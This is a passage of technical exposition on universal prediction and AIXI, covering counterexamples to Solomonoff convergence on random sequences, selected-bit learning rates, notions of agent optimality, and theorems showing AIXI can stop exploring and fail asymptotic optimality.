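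The usual argument for passing from an average to individual sequences also fails for $M$. It applies when a predictor's total error $F(\omega)$ is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate it from below, and the expected total is at most $\varepsilon$. Reweighting $\mu$ by $F/\varepsilon$ then gives a semimeasure that $M$ dominates, so $F/\varepsilon$ is at most a constant times the largest value of $M/\mu$, which is finite on every random sequence. This argument covers computable predictors that dominate $\mu$. But the forecast $M(xb)/M(x)$ is a ratio of two quantities that a program can only approximate from below. A better estimate of the numerator raises the ratio, while a better estimate of the denominator lowers it. The forecasts are therefore not lower semicomputable, and the argument can't be applied to their total error.

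Vladimir Vovk proved in 1987 that if a sequence is random for two computable measures, their forecasts of the bits that occur agree in the limit. Every sequence is random for $M$, since $M/M=1$, so the theorem would imply the convergence result if $M$ were computable.

### A random sequence on which the forecasts fail

*Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* gave the first counterexample in 2004. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2006) gives a fuller account with two proofs. The constructive proof first builds a sequence $\alpha$ bit by bit. Bit $n$ is 0 if appending a 0 gives a string whose probability under $M$ is at most $2^{-n}$, and 1 otherwise.

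This rule keeps $M(\alpha_{1:n})\le2^{-n}$ at every step. If the bound holds after $n-1$ bits, the two continuations have a total probability of at most $2^{-(n-1)}$, so when the one ending in 0 has more than $2^{-n}$, the one ending in 1 has less. A fair coin gives $\alpha_{1:n}$ probability exactly $2^{-n}$. So $\alpha$ is random for the fair coin, with $c=1$, and a converging predictor's forecasts would have to approach 1/2.

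Each infinite sequence can be read as a binary number between 0 and 1. No program can compute $\alpha$, but a program can approximate it from below, because the estimates of $\alpha$ never decrease as the estimates of $M$ rise. The mixture therefore includes a troublesome hypothesis $\nu$, which spreads probability evenly over the numbers below $\alpha$ and gives none to the numbers above. It belongs in the list because the approximations to $\alpha$ yield approximations to $\nu$ from below, and this is the only requirement for membership.

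Suppose $\alpha$ were 0.65, or 0.101001… in binary. (The real $\alpha$ has no such simple description.) $\nu$ assigns probability 0.5 to the numbers whose first bit is 0 and 0.15 to those whose first bit is 1, so it gives the actual first bit, a 1, a probability of 0.15/0.65, or 23%. The second bit is a 0, and $\nu$ gives it 100%, because a 1 there would lead to numbers above $\alpha$. For the next two bits, a 1 and a 0, its forecasts are 17% and 100%. The fair coin gives 50% each time.

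$\nu$ gains on the coin at the 0s of $\alpha$ and loses those gains at the 1s, so it never gives an initial segment of $\alpha$ much more probability than the coin does. Such a $\nu$ can therefore exist even though $\alpha$ is random. Whenever $\alpha$ has a 0 followed by a 1, $\nu$ gives the string up to that 0 at least half as much probability as $M$ does. In a random sequence this pattern occurs at a quarter of all positions.

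Hutter and Muchnik then form $M'=\tfrac89\nu+\tfrac19M$. It dominates every hypothesis that $M$ dominates, with a constant nine times smaller, so it is universal too. At a quarter of all steps, $M'$ gives the next bit a probability of at least 2/3 when the true probability is 1/2, so its error does not converge to zero.

$M'$ is arguably contrived, since it puts eight ninths of its weight on a hypothesis designed to make convergence fail. The non-constructive proof partly answers this objection, because it mixes only an arbitrarily small share of a similar hypothesis into the original $M$. It shows that $M$ or the resulting mixture must fail to converge, without identifying which.

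The sequences on which convergence fails have total probability zero under $\mu$, so the failures don't affect someone who samples data from $\mu$. Hutter and Muchnik also strengthen the guarantee for sampled data. They measure the error at each step by the sum of squared differences between the square roots of the forecast and true probabilities. The total error over all steps exceeds $K(\mu)\ln2$ by $c$ or more with probability at most $e^{-c/2}$. For a source with a 100-bit description, the chance of a total above 89.3 is at most about 1 in 22,000.

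### Two mixtures that converge on every random sequence

The hypothesis $\nu$ that causes the failure is not a computable measure, so a natural remedy is to allow only computable measures as hypotheses. Hutter and Muchnik define $D$ as a weighted sum of all computable measures and prove that its forecasts converge to those of $\mu$ on every sequence that is random for $\mu$.

$D$ is not computable, so the reweighting argument doesn't apply to it directly. But if we cut the list off after $k$ hypotheses, some program computes the resulting sum, because it can contain a finite table recording which of the $k$ are measures. Such a program exists even if nobody can tell which table is correct. The proof applies the argument to each finite sum, bounds how much the forecasts change as more measures are included, and adds up the changes.

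No program can approximate $D$ from below, which makes it a poor replacement for $M$. The second mixture, $W$, fixes this problem. It keeps each semimeasure on the list up to length $n$ only if its probabilities for the strings of that length add up to more than $1-1/n$. A measure passes this test at every length. A semimeasure that loses probability eventually fails, and $W$ then counts its probability as zero for strings of that length or longer. If $\alpha$ were 0.65, the total probability of $\nu$ would be 0.65, and $W$ would drop it after two bits. On long strings only true measures still matter, so on random sequences the forecasts of $W$ approach those of $D$, and therefore those of $\mu$.

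$W$ does not dominate every semimeasure on the original list, so it isn't universal. It does dominate every computable measure, which is all Solomonoff's theorem requires. However, the weights in $W$ fall off so fast that the bound on its expected total error grows in proportion to the position of $\mu$ in the list, whereas the bound for $M$ grows with the logarithm of that position. The known bound for $D$ on individual random sequences is doubly exponential in the complexity of $\mu$, and Hutter and Muchnik found no rate for the convergence of $W$ to $D$. In 2009 Hutter called the convergence rate the major problem left open.

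### Every universal mixture fails somewhere

Hutter and Muchnik did not know whether a better choice of universal semimeasure would avoid the failure. If one did, that would have been a reason to prefer some universal machines over others. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture*, proved that no universal mixture avoids it. For any choice of weights, there is a sequence that is random for the fair coin and on which the mixture's forecasts don't converge to 1/2. This includes the mixture with weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so the textbook theorem is false for $M$ itself.

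Their first theorem has a short proof. It builds $\alpha$ from the mixture as before and uses a hypothesis that equals $M$ on every string until the string has a 1 where the rule for $\alpha$ requires a 0. From that 1 on, the hypothesis gives the string probability zero. The hypothesis equals $M$ along $\alpha$, so it keeps its starting weight $w$. At every 0 in $\alpha$, it drops the probability that $M$ gives to a 1 without giving it to a 0, so the probabilities that $M$ gives to 0 and 1 fall short of 1 by at least $w\cdot M(1\mid\alpha_{<n})$. The fair coin also keeps a positive share of the weight, so this shortfall does not shrink to zero, and the two forecasts can't both tend to 1/2.

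The second theorem rules out the remaining possibility, that only the forecast for the wrong bit fails to converge. Its proof, by contradiction, is much harder. Suppose the forecasts of the actual bits did tend to 1/2. Then removing half of $\nu$'s share from $M$ would leave a universal mixture that, far enough along the sequence, gives every 1 just before a 0 a probability above 1/2 by a fixed margin. Lattimore and Hutter use this bias to describe long initial stretches of $\alpha$ in fewer bits than a random sequence allows.

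The 2004 question is therefore answered for mixtures, but some universal semimeasures are not mixtures, and Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether any of those converges on all random sequences. They also cite Kenshi Miyabe's result that every universal semimeasure on the list converges on the 2-random sequences, which pass even those tests that can look up whether any given program halts. The sequence $\alpha$ can be computed with such a lookup, so it is not 2-random.

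The textbook statement also claimed the converse, that forecasts converge only on random sequences. Hutter and Muchnik refuted this as well by showing that for every universal semimeasure, there is a computable $\mu$ and a sequence that is not random for $\mu$ on which the ratio of the forecasts still tends to 1.

### A pattern in half the bits

In the selected-bits problem, each even-numbered bit copies the one before it and the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Dominance alone does not ensure that $M$ learns to predict the even bits. The hypothesis "toss a coin for each odd bit, then copy it" gives every such string of $2n$ bits probability $2^{-n}$, so $M$'s total log loss is at most $n$ bits plus a constant. If $M$ lost a full bit on each odd position, its total loss on the even positions would be at most that constant. But uncomputable bits can be easier to predict than coin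 tosses. If nine in ten of the odd bits are 0, $M$ may lose only about half a bit on each, and the bound then allows its loss on the even positions to grow without limit. A biased-coin hypothesis gives a tight enough bound in this case, but for some sequences every computable hypothesis has a total loss that exceeds $M$'s by an ever-growing amount.

In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane used a different method to prove their positive result for $M_{\text{norm}}$. They represent a pattern by a computable rule $f$ that reads the bits so far and either predicts the next one or abstains. On the given sequence, $f$ must predict infinitely often and never be wrong.

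The proof concerns programs that follow the sequence up to some position where $f$ predicts, and then print the wrong bit. We can turn each one into a program that prints the string ending in that bit and halts, because the first disagreement with $f$ shows where to stop. $M$ therefore gives this string a weight of at most about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its complexity. Flipping the last bit changes $K$ by at most a constant, so the same estimate holds with the complexity of the correct string. As the correct string gets longer, programs that print it and halt carry negligible weight compared with programs whose output begins with it, so the wrong bit's share tends to zero.

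The last comparison bounds only the probability of the wrong bit, not the probability that an unnormalized $M$ gives to there being no next bit, so $M$ can still fail on repeated bits. Lattimore and colleagues remark that other results in the field do not depend on normalization. They also suspect that their theorem fails if $f$ may abstain by running forever, though it still holds if $f$ halts on every initial stretch of the actual sequence.

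One step, the claim that halting programs become negligible on every sequence, had no published proof. It came from a private communication by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky. Bruno Bauwens and German Kuznetsov report in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (October 2026) that they looked for a public version and found none. Their own theorems give a separate proof that the errors tend to zero.

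### How fast the pattern is learned

Suppose a program of $k$ bits decides whether a string fits the pattern. At each position where the pattern fixes the next bit, the error is the probability that normalized $M$ gives to the wrong bit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for every $\gamma>1$ the sum of the errors, each raised to the power $\gamma$, is at most of order $k^{2\gamma}2^{\gamma k}$. Because this sum is finite, the errors converge to zero.

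The proof uses a game between two players who each raise the values of a semimeasure. Alice puts probability on strings that break the pattern, and Bob tries to put enough on strings that keep it. If Alice plays ever better approximations to $M$, Bob's winning strategy yields a semimeasure that a program given the pattern can approximate from below. $M$ therefore dominates this semimeasure with a constant that shrinks roughly as $2^{-k}$, which produces the exponential factor. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound holds.

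The plain sum of the errors behaves worse. On a computable sequence it stays below about $k\ln2$, but for a pattern as simple as a 0 in every even position, there are arbitrarily long strings of length $N$ on which it reaches the order of $\log N/(\log\log N)^2$. This expression grows without bound, but so slowly that it is only about 10 at $N=2^{1024}$.

Online classification is the most practical case. When sorting films into black-and-white and color, for example, the rule is simple, but any realistic probability distribution over films is enormously complex, and Solomonoff's bound grows with the complexity of both. Bauwens and Kuznetsov allow arbitrary inputs and assume that a $k$-bit program computes the labels within some fixed computable time limit. The sum of the errors to the power $\gamma$ is then at most of order $k^{1+\gamma}(\log k)^{2\gamma}$, with a constant that depends on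 the time limit.

The improvement comes from treating all candidate classifiers together. There are fewer than $2^k$ of them, and each predicts every label. If we follow the majority, each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so we make fewer than $k$ mistakes. General patterns lack this structure, because one rule may leave a bit free where another fixes it. The table gives the orders of growth, without constant factors.

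| Bits to predict | Sum of squared errors | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|
| All bits of a computable sequence | at most $k$ | at most $k$ |
| Bits fixed by a computable pattern | at most $k^4\,2^{2k}$ | no constant bound in general |
| Labels from a time-limited classifier | at most $k^3(\log k)^4$ | no constant bound in general |

For $k=100$, the two larger expressions in the middle column are about $10^{68}$ and $2\times10^9$. These are upper bounds, and the true errors may be far smaller. The paper is very new. Bauwens and Kuznetsov report that a review by ChatGPT found a major mistake in a theorem they have since deleted, so the remaining proofs deserve an independent check.

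The sum of errors can be unbounded even for a classifier that labels everything 0, because $M$ has to predict the inputs as well as the labels. Bauwens and Kuznetsov compare $M$ with a mixture that takes each input as given, so its probability changes only when a label arrives. The product of the label probabilities is then the probability of the whole label sequence, and the standard proof bounds the sum of errors by $k\ln2$ plus a constant, without normalization. AIXI's mixture $\xi$ has this form, with the agent's actions as inputs and its percepts as labels.

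## Why accurate prediction does not guarantee good action

With the agent's actions as inputs, $\xi$ learns to predict the percepts that follow them. One guarantee about value comes with this almost for free. For every environment $\mu$ in the class and every policy $\pi$,

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h)\;\to\;0$$

with probability 1 along the history $h$ that $\pi$ generates in $\mu$. This result is on-policy value convergence. An agent that follows a policy ends up with a correct estimate of how much reward the policy will bring.

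The proof starts with a fixed policy $\pi$, under which agent and environment together form an ordinary random source of actions and percepts. Dominance holds for this combined source because the policy's action probabilities multiply both sides of the inequality by the same factor. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, the forecasts of $\xi$ and $\mu$ about the whole future under $\pi$ therefore merge. A value is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, so if two distributions differ by at most $\delta$ on the probability of every event, their values also differ by at most $\delta$.

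Leike also proves versions for weaker predictors. If the effective horizon is bounded, the predictor only has to predict finite stretches of the future accurately. If its forecasts converge only on time average, so do the value estimates based on them. One such predictor is the speed prior, a relative of $M$ that also penalizes hypotheses for long running times. Its guarantee covers environments whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time.

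### Actions the agent never takes

The convergence statement has the same policy $\pi$ on both sides, so it covers only forecasts of what happens when $\pi$ is followed. Suppose two environments respond identically to everything $\pi$ does and differ only in their response to an action that $\pi$ never takes. Both assign the same probability to every history that $\pi$ can generate, so the odds between them stay at the prior odds. Dominance still holds for the untaken action, but it ensures only that the true environment contributes to the forecast with whatever weight it has, and following $\pi$ produces no data that could raise this weight relative to the other environment's.

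Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses between two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives either a reward of 1 every time or a reward of 0 every time, and the agent assigns a 5% probability to B always giving 1.

If the agent tries B and it is good, the agent keeps taking B and gets a value of 1. If B is bad, the agent gets 0 once and goes back to A, for a value of $0.9\times0.5=0.45$. Trying B is therefore worth

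$$0.05\times1+0.95\times0.45=0.4775,$$

which is less than the 0.5 that A brings. Putting the experiment off doesn't help, since the agent will face the same numbers at every later step. So the Bayes-optimal agent never tries B.

Suppose B is in fact good. The agent expects 0.5 from its own policy and gets 0.5, so its value estimate is perfect from the first step, but it falls short of the best possible value by 0.5 at every step.

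To find how much belief in B would be enough, write $p$ for the probability that B is good. Trying B pays if

$$p+(1-p)\,\frac{\gamma}{2}>\frac12,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma=0.9$ the threshold is $0.1/1.1$, or about 9.1%. The condition is equivalent to $p/(1-p)>1-\gamma$, where the left side is the odds that B is good and the right side measures the agent's impatience. At 5% the odds are 1 to 19, so an agent with a discount factor above about 0.947 would try B. But for any fixed discount factor, some priors make the odds too low for the agent to try B. If the good version of B takes ten more bits to describe than the bad one, the odds under the universal weights are 1 to 1,024, and the agent tries B only if its discount factor exceeds about 0.999.

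Leaving B alone is the right policy, not an error of reasoning, if the 5% probability that B is good is well founded. In twenty worlds of which one has a good B, trying B loses 0.05 of value in nineteen and gains 0.5 in one, which is a net loss. But a convergence guarantee also has to hold in the one world where B is good. Whether the agent counts as "optimal" therefore depends on whether we judge it by its average value across the worlds or require convergence in every one.

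### Several meanings of optimal

A policy is Pareto-optimal for a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and strictly better in at least one. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proves that the Bayes-optimal policy is always Pareto-optimal. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest value under the mixture, where a policy's value is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments. A policy that did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere would have a higher average, which is impossible.

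Pareto optimality is a weak standard. In the A/B example, it is met both by always taking A, which does best when B is bad, and by trying B once and then keeping the better action, which does best when B is good. In the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto-optimal.

Hutter also proved a stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality. If we switch from the Bayes-optimal policy to another, the prior-weighted gains in some environments can't exceed the prior-weighted losses in others. In the example, the gain from trying B is $0.05\times0.5=0.025$ and the loss is $0.95\times0.05=0.0475$. This standard does distinguish between policies, but Leike shows that it is equivalent to maximizing value under the mixture, so the choice of prior determines which policies meet it.

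Asymptotic optimality, which is defined without a prior, requires the gap $V^*_\mu(h)-V^\pi_\mu(h)$ to converge to zero in every environment $\mu$ of the class, along the history that $\pi$ generates in $\mu$. The strong form requires the gap to converge almost surely, the in-mean form requires its expectation to converge, and the weak form requires its average over time to converge almost surely. Always taking A fails all three, because the gap stays at 0.5 when B is good.

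The strong form implies both the weak form and the in-mean form, but neither of those implies the other. An agent that has a gap of 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and no gap otherwise, satisfies the weak form but not the in-mean form. An agent can also satisfy the in-mean form but not the weak form. Suppose that for each $n$ the agent has a gap of 1 at all steps from $2^n$ to $2^{n+1}-1$ with probability $1/n$, independently for each block, and no gap otherwise. The expected gap tends to zero. With probability 1, however, infinitely many blocks have a gap of 1 throughout, and by the end of each such block the agent has had a gap of 1 at more than half of all steps so far, so the average over time does not converge to zero.

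### Heaven and hell

An agent can make an irreversible mistake and still be asymptotically optimal. Leike illustrates this with a pair of environments from Hutter's 2005 book. In $\mu_1$, choosing $\alpha$ at the first step leads to hell, where the reward is 0 forever, and choosing $\beta$ leads to heaven, where it is 1 forever. In $\mu_2$ the two actions are swapped. In both environments, the agent's actions after the first step do not affect its reward.

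A policy that chooses $\alpha$ with probability $q$ has an expected reward per step of $1-q$ in $\mu_1$ and $q$ in $\mu_2$. These add up to 1, while the best policy for each environment gets 1 in that environment, so every policy falls short of the best by at least 1/2 in one of them. An agent that knows nothing about the first choice can't avoid this loss by learning, because it finds out which choice is better only by making one.

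Suppose an agent chose wrongly and is now in hell. The best value any policy can reach from its present history is 0, and its own policy also has value 0. Because the gap is zero, the agent counts as strongly asymptotically optimal. It reaches this status at step 2 because its wrong choice ruled out all future reward.

Regret does measure this loss. Over $m$ steps, it is the expected total reward of the best policy, followed from the first step, minus the agent's own expected total reward. Regret is sublinear if its ratio to $m$ goes to zero as $m$ grows. In the heaven–hell pair, no policy has sublinear regret in both environments.

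| Standard | Always taking A, with a 5% prior on good B | Choosing $\alpha$ in the heaven–hell pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | passes | passes |
| Balanced Pareto optimality | passes | passes if $\mu_2$ has at least half the weight |
| Asymptotic optimality, any form | fails | passes |
| Sublinear regret | fails | fails |

Leike calls an environment recoverable if an agent can follow any policy up to step $t$, then switch to the optimal one, and lose an amount of value that vanishes as $t$ grows, compared with acting optimally throughout. In such an environment, asymptotic optimality in mean implies sublinear regret, provided that the discount weights are positive and never increase and that the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. The converse is false. Suppose an agent chooses between an arm that gives reward 1 and an arm that gives reward 0, and picks the wrong arm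 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its regret is sublinear, with only 20 mistakes in the first million steps, but it is not asymptotically optimal because the value gap is at least $1-\gamma$ at every mistake.

### Hutter's theorem on self-optimizing policies

A policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if it approaches the best possible value in every environment in the class. Hutter's main result of 2002 is that if any policy is self-optimizing for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is too. This does not by itself show that AIXI is self-optimizing, because the result assumes that such a policy exists.

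Hutter proved one version for agents with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and no discounting. The class of environments must be finite or countable, rewards must be bounded, and every environment must have positive weight. The main assumption is that there are policies, one for each $m$, whose shortfall per step from the best policy for the environment tends to zero in every environment of the class as $m$ grows. Under these conditions, the shortfall per step of the Bayes-optimal policies also tends to zero.

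The A/B example satisfies this premise. Trying B once loses at most half a unit of reward over a lifetime of $m$ steps, so the shortfall per step is at most $0.5/m$. The Bayes-optimal agent tries B if its lifetime exceeds 19 steps. At exactly 19 steps it is indifferent, and if it stays with A it loses 9.5 units when B is good. This loss equals Hutter's bound, which is the competing policy's loss averaged over the prior ($0.95\times0.5$), divided by the weight of the true environment (0.05).

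As Hutter points out, this version compares a series of agents, each with a longer lifetime fixed in advance, and does not describe one agent that improves with age. His second version does, using discounted value. Let $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$ be policies, where $\pi_t$ is the one we would switch to at step $t$, and write $w(\nu\mid h)$ for the weight of hypothesis $\nu$ after history $h$. The Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_\xi$ then satisfies

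$$w(\mu\mid h)\big[V^*_\mu-V^{\pi_\xi}_\mu\big]\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\big[V^*_\nu-V^{\pi_\xi}_\nu\big]\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\big[V^*_\nu-V^{\pi_t}_\nu\big],$$

with all values taken from $h$ onward. The first inequality holds because every term in the sum is nonnegative and the left side is one of them. The second holds because $\pi_\xi$ has the highest weighted average value of all policies. If the shortfall of $\pi_t$ tends to zero in every environment, so does the right side. By dominance, the weight of the true environment does not shrink to zero, so we can divide by it, and the shortfall of $\pi_\xi$ in $\mu$ vanishes.

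This argument uses the same history $h$ throughout. For the conclusion to apply to the Bayes agent, $h$ must be the history that the Bayes agent generates in $\mu$. The policies $\pi_t$ must therefore do well when they take over from the Bayes agent at step $t$, with only the information the Bayes agent has collected. It is not enough for them to do well on histories they generate themselves.

The A/B example with $\gamma=0.9$ shows the difference. A policy that tries B at the first step and then keeps the better action has no shortfall on its own history from step 2 on, whichever version of B is real, so it is asymptotically optimal. The Bayes agent is not, and the theorem does not imply that it is, because the theorem's premise concerns the Bayes agent's history, on which B is never tried. A policy that takes over on that history at step $t$ either tries B immediately and falls short by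 0.05 if B is bad, or waits and falls short by at least 0.05 if B is good. Neither shortfall shrinks as $t$ grows, so the premise fails.

Hutter's 2002 paper includes the caveat that the conclusion holds for action histories that satisfy the condition. It adds that one usually has to prove the condition for all action histories, because the Bayes agent's own actions are hard to characterize. Leike's restatement includes the history in the theorem itself. He interprets the theorem to mean that if another policy generates the history and explores enough, the Bayes agent learns enough to act well from then on.

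### Where the premise holds

Hutter showed that the premise holds for ergodic Markov decision processes. He calls a process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often, a weak condition that still excludes traps.

For a lifetime of $m$ steps, the competing policy acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ steps, estimates the transition probabilities from the resulting observations, and then follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. The random phase takes up a fraction $m^{-1/3}$ of the lifetime, which is about 10,000 steps in a million, or 1%. The estimates come from $m^{2/3}$ observations, so their error is also of order $m^{-1/3}$. The total shortfall per step is at most a constant times $m^{-1/3}$, where the constant depends on the environment.

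In the discounted version, $\pi_t$ ignores the history and explores from scratch, starting at step $t$. The proof relies on this because such a policy does equally well after every history, including the one that the Bayes agent generates.

However, the reward lost by exploring from scratch must become small as $t$ grows. For this, Hutter requires the ratio of successive discount weights, $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t$, to tend to 1, so that the effective horizon grows without limit. Weights of $1/t^2$ satisfy this condition, but geometric discounting does not, since its ratio is always $\gamma < 1$.

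We can see the condition at work in the A/B example, which is about the simplest ergodic process there is. Compare trying B at step $t$ with trying it one step later. If B is good, trying now gains half of $\gamma_t$. If B is bad, trying now moves a loss of 0.5 forward by one step, which costs half of $\gamma_t-\gamma_{t+1}$. Trying now is therefore better if

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\;>\;1-\frac{\gamma_{t+1}}{\gamma_t}.$$

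Under geometric discounting, the right side is $1-\gamma$ at every step, which gives the earlier threshold. With weights of $1/t^2$, the right side falls toward zero, so the agent eventually tries B, however small $p$ is. If $p$ is 5%, it tries B at step 37.

The theorem also requires every environment in the agent's mixture to be ergodic, not just the true one. AIXI's mixture contains every environment a program can express, including some where the agent can get permanently stuck with high or low reward. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to AIXI, even in a small and harmless Markov decision process.

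The premise of Hutter's theorem fails for the class of all computable environments. With a fixed lifetime, the heaven–hell pair proves this, because every policy falls short by at least 1/2 per step in one of the two environments, however large $m$ is. With discounting, Orseau's theorem shows that the conclusion fails along the agent's own histories, so the premise must fail there too. Hutter's theorem is still correct, but it gives no guarantee for AIXI in the class of environments AIXI was designed for.

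### When expected value exists

We have assumed that every policy has an expected value to compare. This holds when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount weights have a finite sum. If utility is unbounded, the expected value under the universal prior does not converge.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) contains the first result of this kind. The agent chooses an input to an unknown function on the natural numbers, and gives positive probability to every computable function that fits the data so far. For a computable utility function on the outputs, expected utility converges if and only if the utility function is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) covers an agent that acts and observes step by step. If a program can find, for any given number, a percept sequence whose utility exceeds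 it, every policy has infinite or undefined expected utility.

Expected utility can diverge when utility is unbounded, because enormous numbers can have short descriptions. An environment that yields $10^{10^{10}}$ units of utility might need only 100 more bits to describe than a mundane one. Its prior weight is then lower by a factor of about $10^{30}$, which is negligible compared with the utility. For any computable function of $n$, the largest number that the first $n$ programs can print exceeds that function infinitely often, while the prior weights in de Blanc's setting have a computable lower bound. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore contribute at least 1 each to the expected utility. More data don't help, because for every history, some environments reproduce it exactly and yield enormous utility afterwards.

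De Blanc considers several ways to avoid divergent expected utility. His theorem no longer applies if one shrinks the hypothesis class or lets utility depend on something other than percepts. An uncomputable utility can also be unbounded and still have a finite expectation, as when the utility of a percept sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity. The simplest remedy is to bound the utility, as AIXI's discounted rewards do.

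Another difficulty is that the probabilities $\xi$ assigns to the next step can add up to less than 1, because some programs stall. Solomonoff's prediction bound holds however one interprets the missing probability, but the interpretation can change which policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes action 2, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. Always taking action 1 has value 1, and always taking action 2 has value $2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\dots\right)=\tfrac23$, so action 1 is better. If we instead rescaled the probabilities at each step to add up to 1, as Solomonoff's normalization does, always taking action 2 would have value 2 and would be the better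 policy.

AIXI's usual rule gives the missing probability no reward, which fits interpreting it as a chance of death. It can also be interpreted as ignorance about what comes next. For that interpretation, Wyeth and Hutter compute value with a Choquet integral, which extends expectation to non-additive probabilities and here assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuation. If the lowest possible reward is zero, both interpretations give AIXI's usual value function.

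They differ for other utilities, and the zero point of the reward scale also matters. With ordinary probabilities, subtracting the same amount from every reward changes no preference. In the example, subtracting 3 gives action 1 a reward of −2 and action 2 a reward of −1. Under the death reading, always taking action 1 is now worth −2 and always taking action 2 is worth −1/3, so the agent prefers action 2, which may end its life. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Martin and colleagues on such suicidal behavior in agents with negative rewards.

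Even when every policy has a finite value, there may be no best one. Suppose an agent may press a button once, and pressing it at step $k$ has utility $1-1/k$. Pressing one step later is always better, but never pressing has utility 0, so no policy is optimal. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly. The button example violates this condition because, even after a million steps of waiting, the choice between pressing the button and never pressing it can still change the utility by almost 1. Discounted rewards between 0 and 1 satisfy the condition.

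## Results against a general guarantee for AIXI

Before 2010, it seemed possible that AIXI would learn to act well in every computable environment, but no theorem implied it. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that Hutter conjectured in his book that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every computable environment, including random ones, its shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero on average over time. A proof that AIXI lacks this property also shows that it lacks strong asymptotic optimality.

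A second expectation concerned the choices that AIXI's definition leaves open, which are the sets of actions and observations, the horizon, and the universal machine that fixes the weights. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter wrote that AIXI is essentially unique only if these choices make no essential difference, and added, "I expect this to be true, but it has not been proven yet." He ranked the question last in importance. The expectation is reasonable for prediction, where changing the machine raises the error bound by a fixed amount, but it is false for AIXI if we allow every universal machine.

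### AIXI stops exploring

Orseau gave the first refutation in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010). He proved that AIXI is sometimes suboptimal, and extended the result to agents with an infinite horizon and to any static prior, meaning any set of starting weights that change only through Bayesian updating. He returned to the problem in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013).

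Lattimore and Hutter's key idea is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2 and a risky action always gives 0. AIXI may try the risky action a few times in case it gives a higher reward. Each failure shifts weight away from the hypotheses that predicted one. Under geometric discounting, the reward given up by trying again stays the same, so once the odds of a higher reward fall below a fixed threshold, as in the A/B example, AIXI keeps to the safe action. After that, it collects no data that could raise the odds again.

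Let $T$ be the last step at which AIXI tries the risky action, and suppose the environment is changed so that this action gives 1 at every step after $T$. The changed environment is still computable, because its program only has to contain the number $T$. AIXI receives the same percepts as before, so it takes the same actions. After $T$ it gets 1/2 at every step while 1 is available, so the gap stays at 1/2 and its average over time does not go to zero.

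This sketch assumes that the agent stops exploring, which a full proof has to establish for whatever prior the agent has. With some priors, AIXI would keep trying the risky action forever in this environment, and the proof would need a different environment. *AIXIjs* (2017), a paper on a software demonstration of such agents, gives the general theorem that no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal in any class that contains all computable environments. Unlike in the A/B example, raising the agent's starting odds on the untried action doesn't help, because some environment withholds the reward until the agent has stopped looking for it.

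### What no deterministic policy can do

Hutter argued in 2009 that nobody should blame AIXI for failing at tasks that no policy can solve, so it matters whether another policy would have succeeded. Lattimore and Hutter studied this question for deterministic computable environments, a smaller class than AIXI's, which makes their negative results stronger. They proved that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class if the discount function is computable.

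The proof uses two environments with the actions "up" and "down". In the first, up always gives reward 1/2 and down always gives 0. A strongly optimal policy can play down occasionally in this environment, but there is a step $T$ after which it makes no long runs of down. A run is long if its steps carry more than a quarter of the discounted weight, counted from the start of the run, which takes 29 steps for $\gamma=0.99$. At the start of a long run, the policy's value is below 3/8, while always playing up has value 1/2. If the policy made infinitely many long runs, the gap would exceed 1/8 infinitely often, but strong optimality requires the gap to tend to zero.

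The second environment is identical up to step $T$. After that, up still gives 1/2, and down still gives 0 until the agent completes a long run, from which point down gives 1. The policy never completes one, so it sees exactly what it saw in the first environment and gets at most 1/2. An agent that played down from any later step onward would lose at most a quarter of the weight before the reward of 1 began, so its value would be at least 3/4. The gap in the second environment is therefore at least 1/4 at every step after $T$. (The discount function has to be computable because the second environment must know how long a long run is.)

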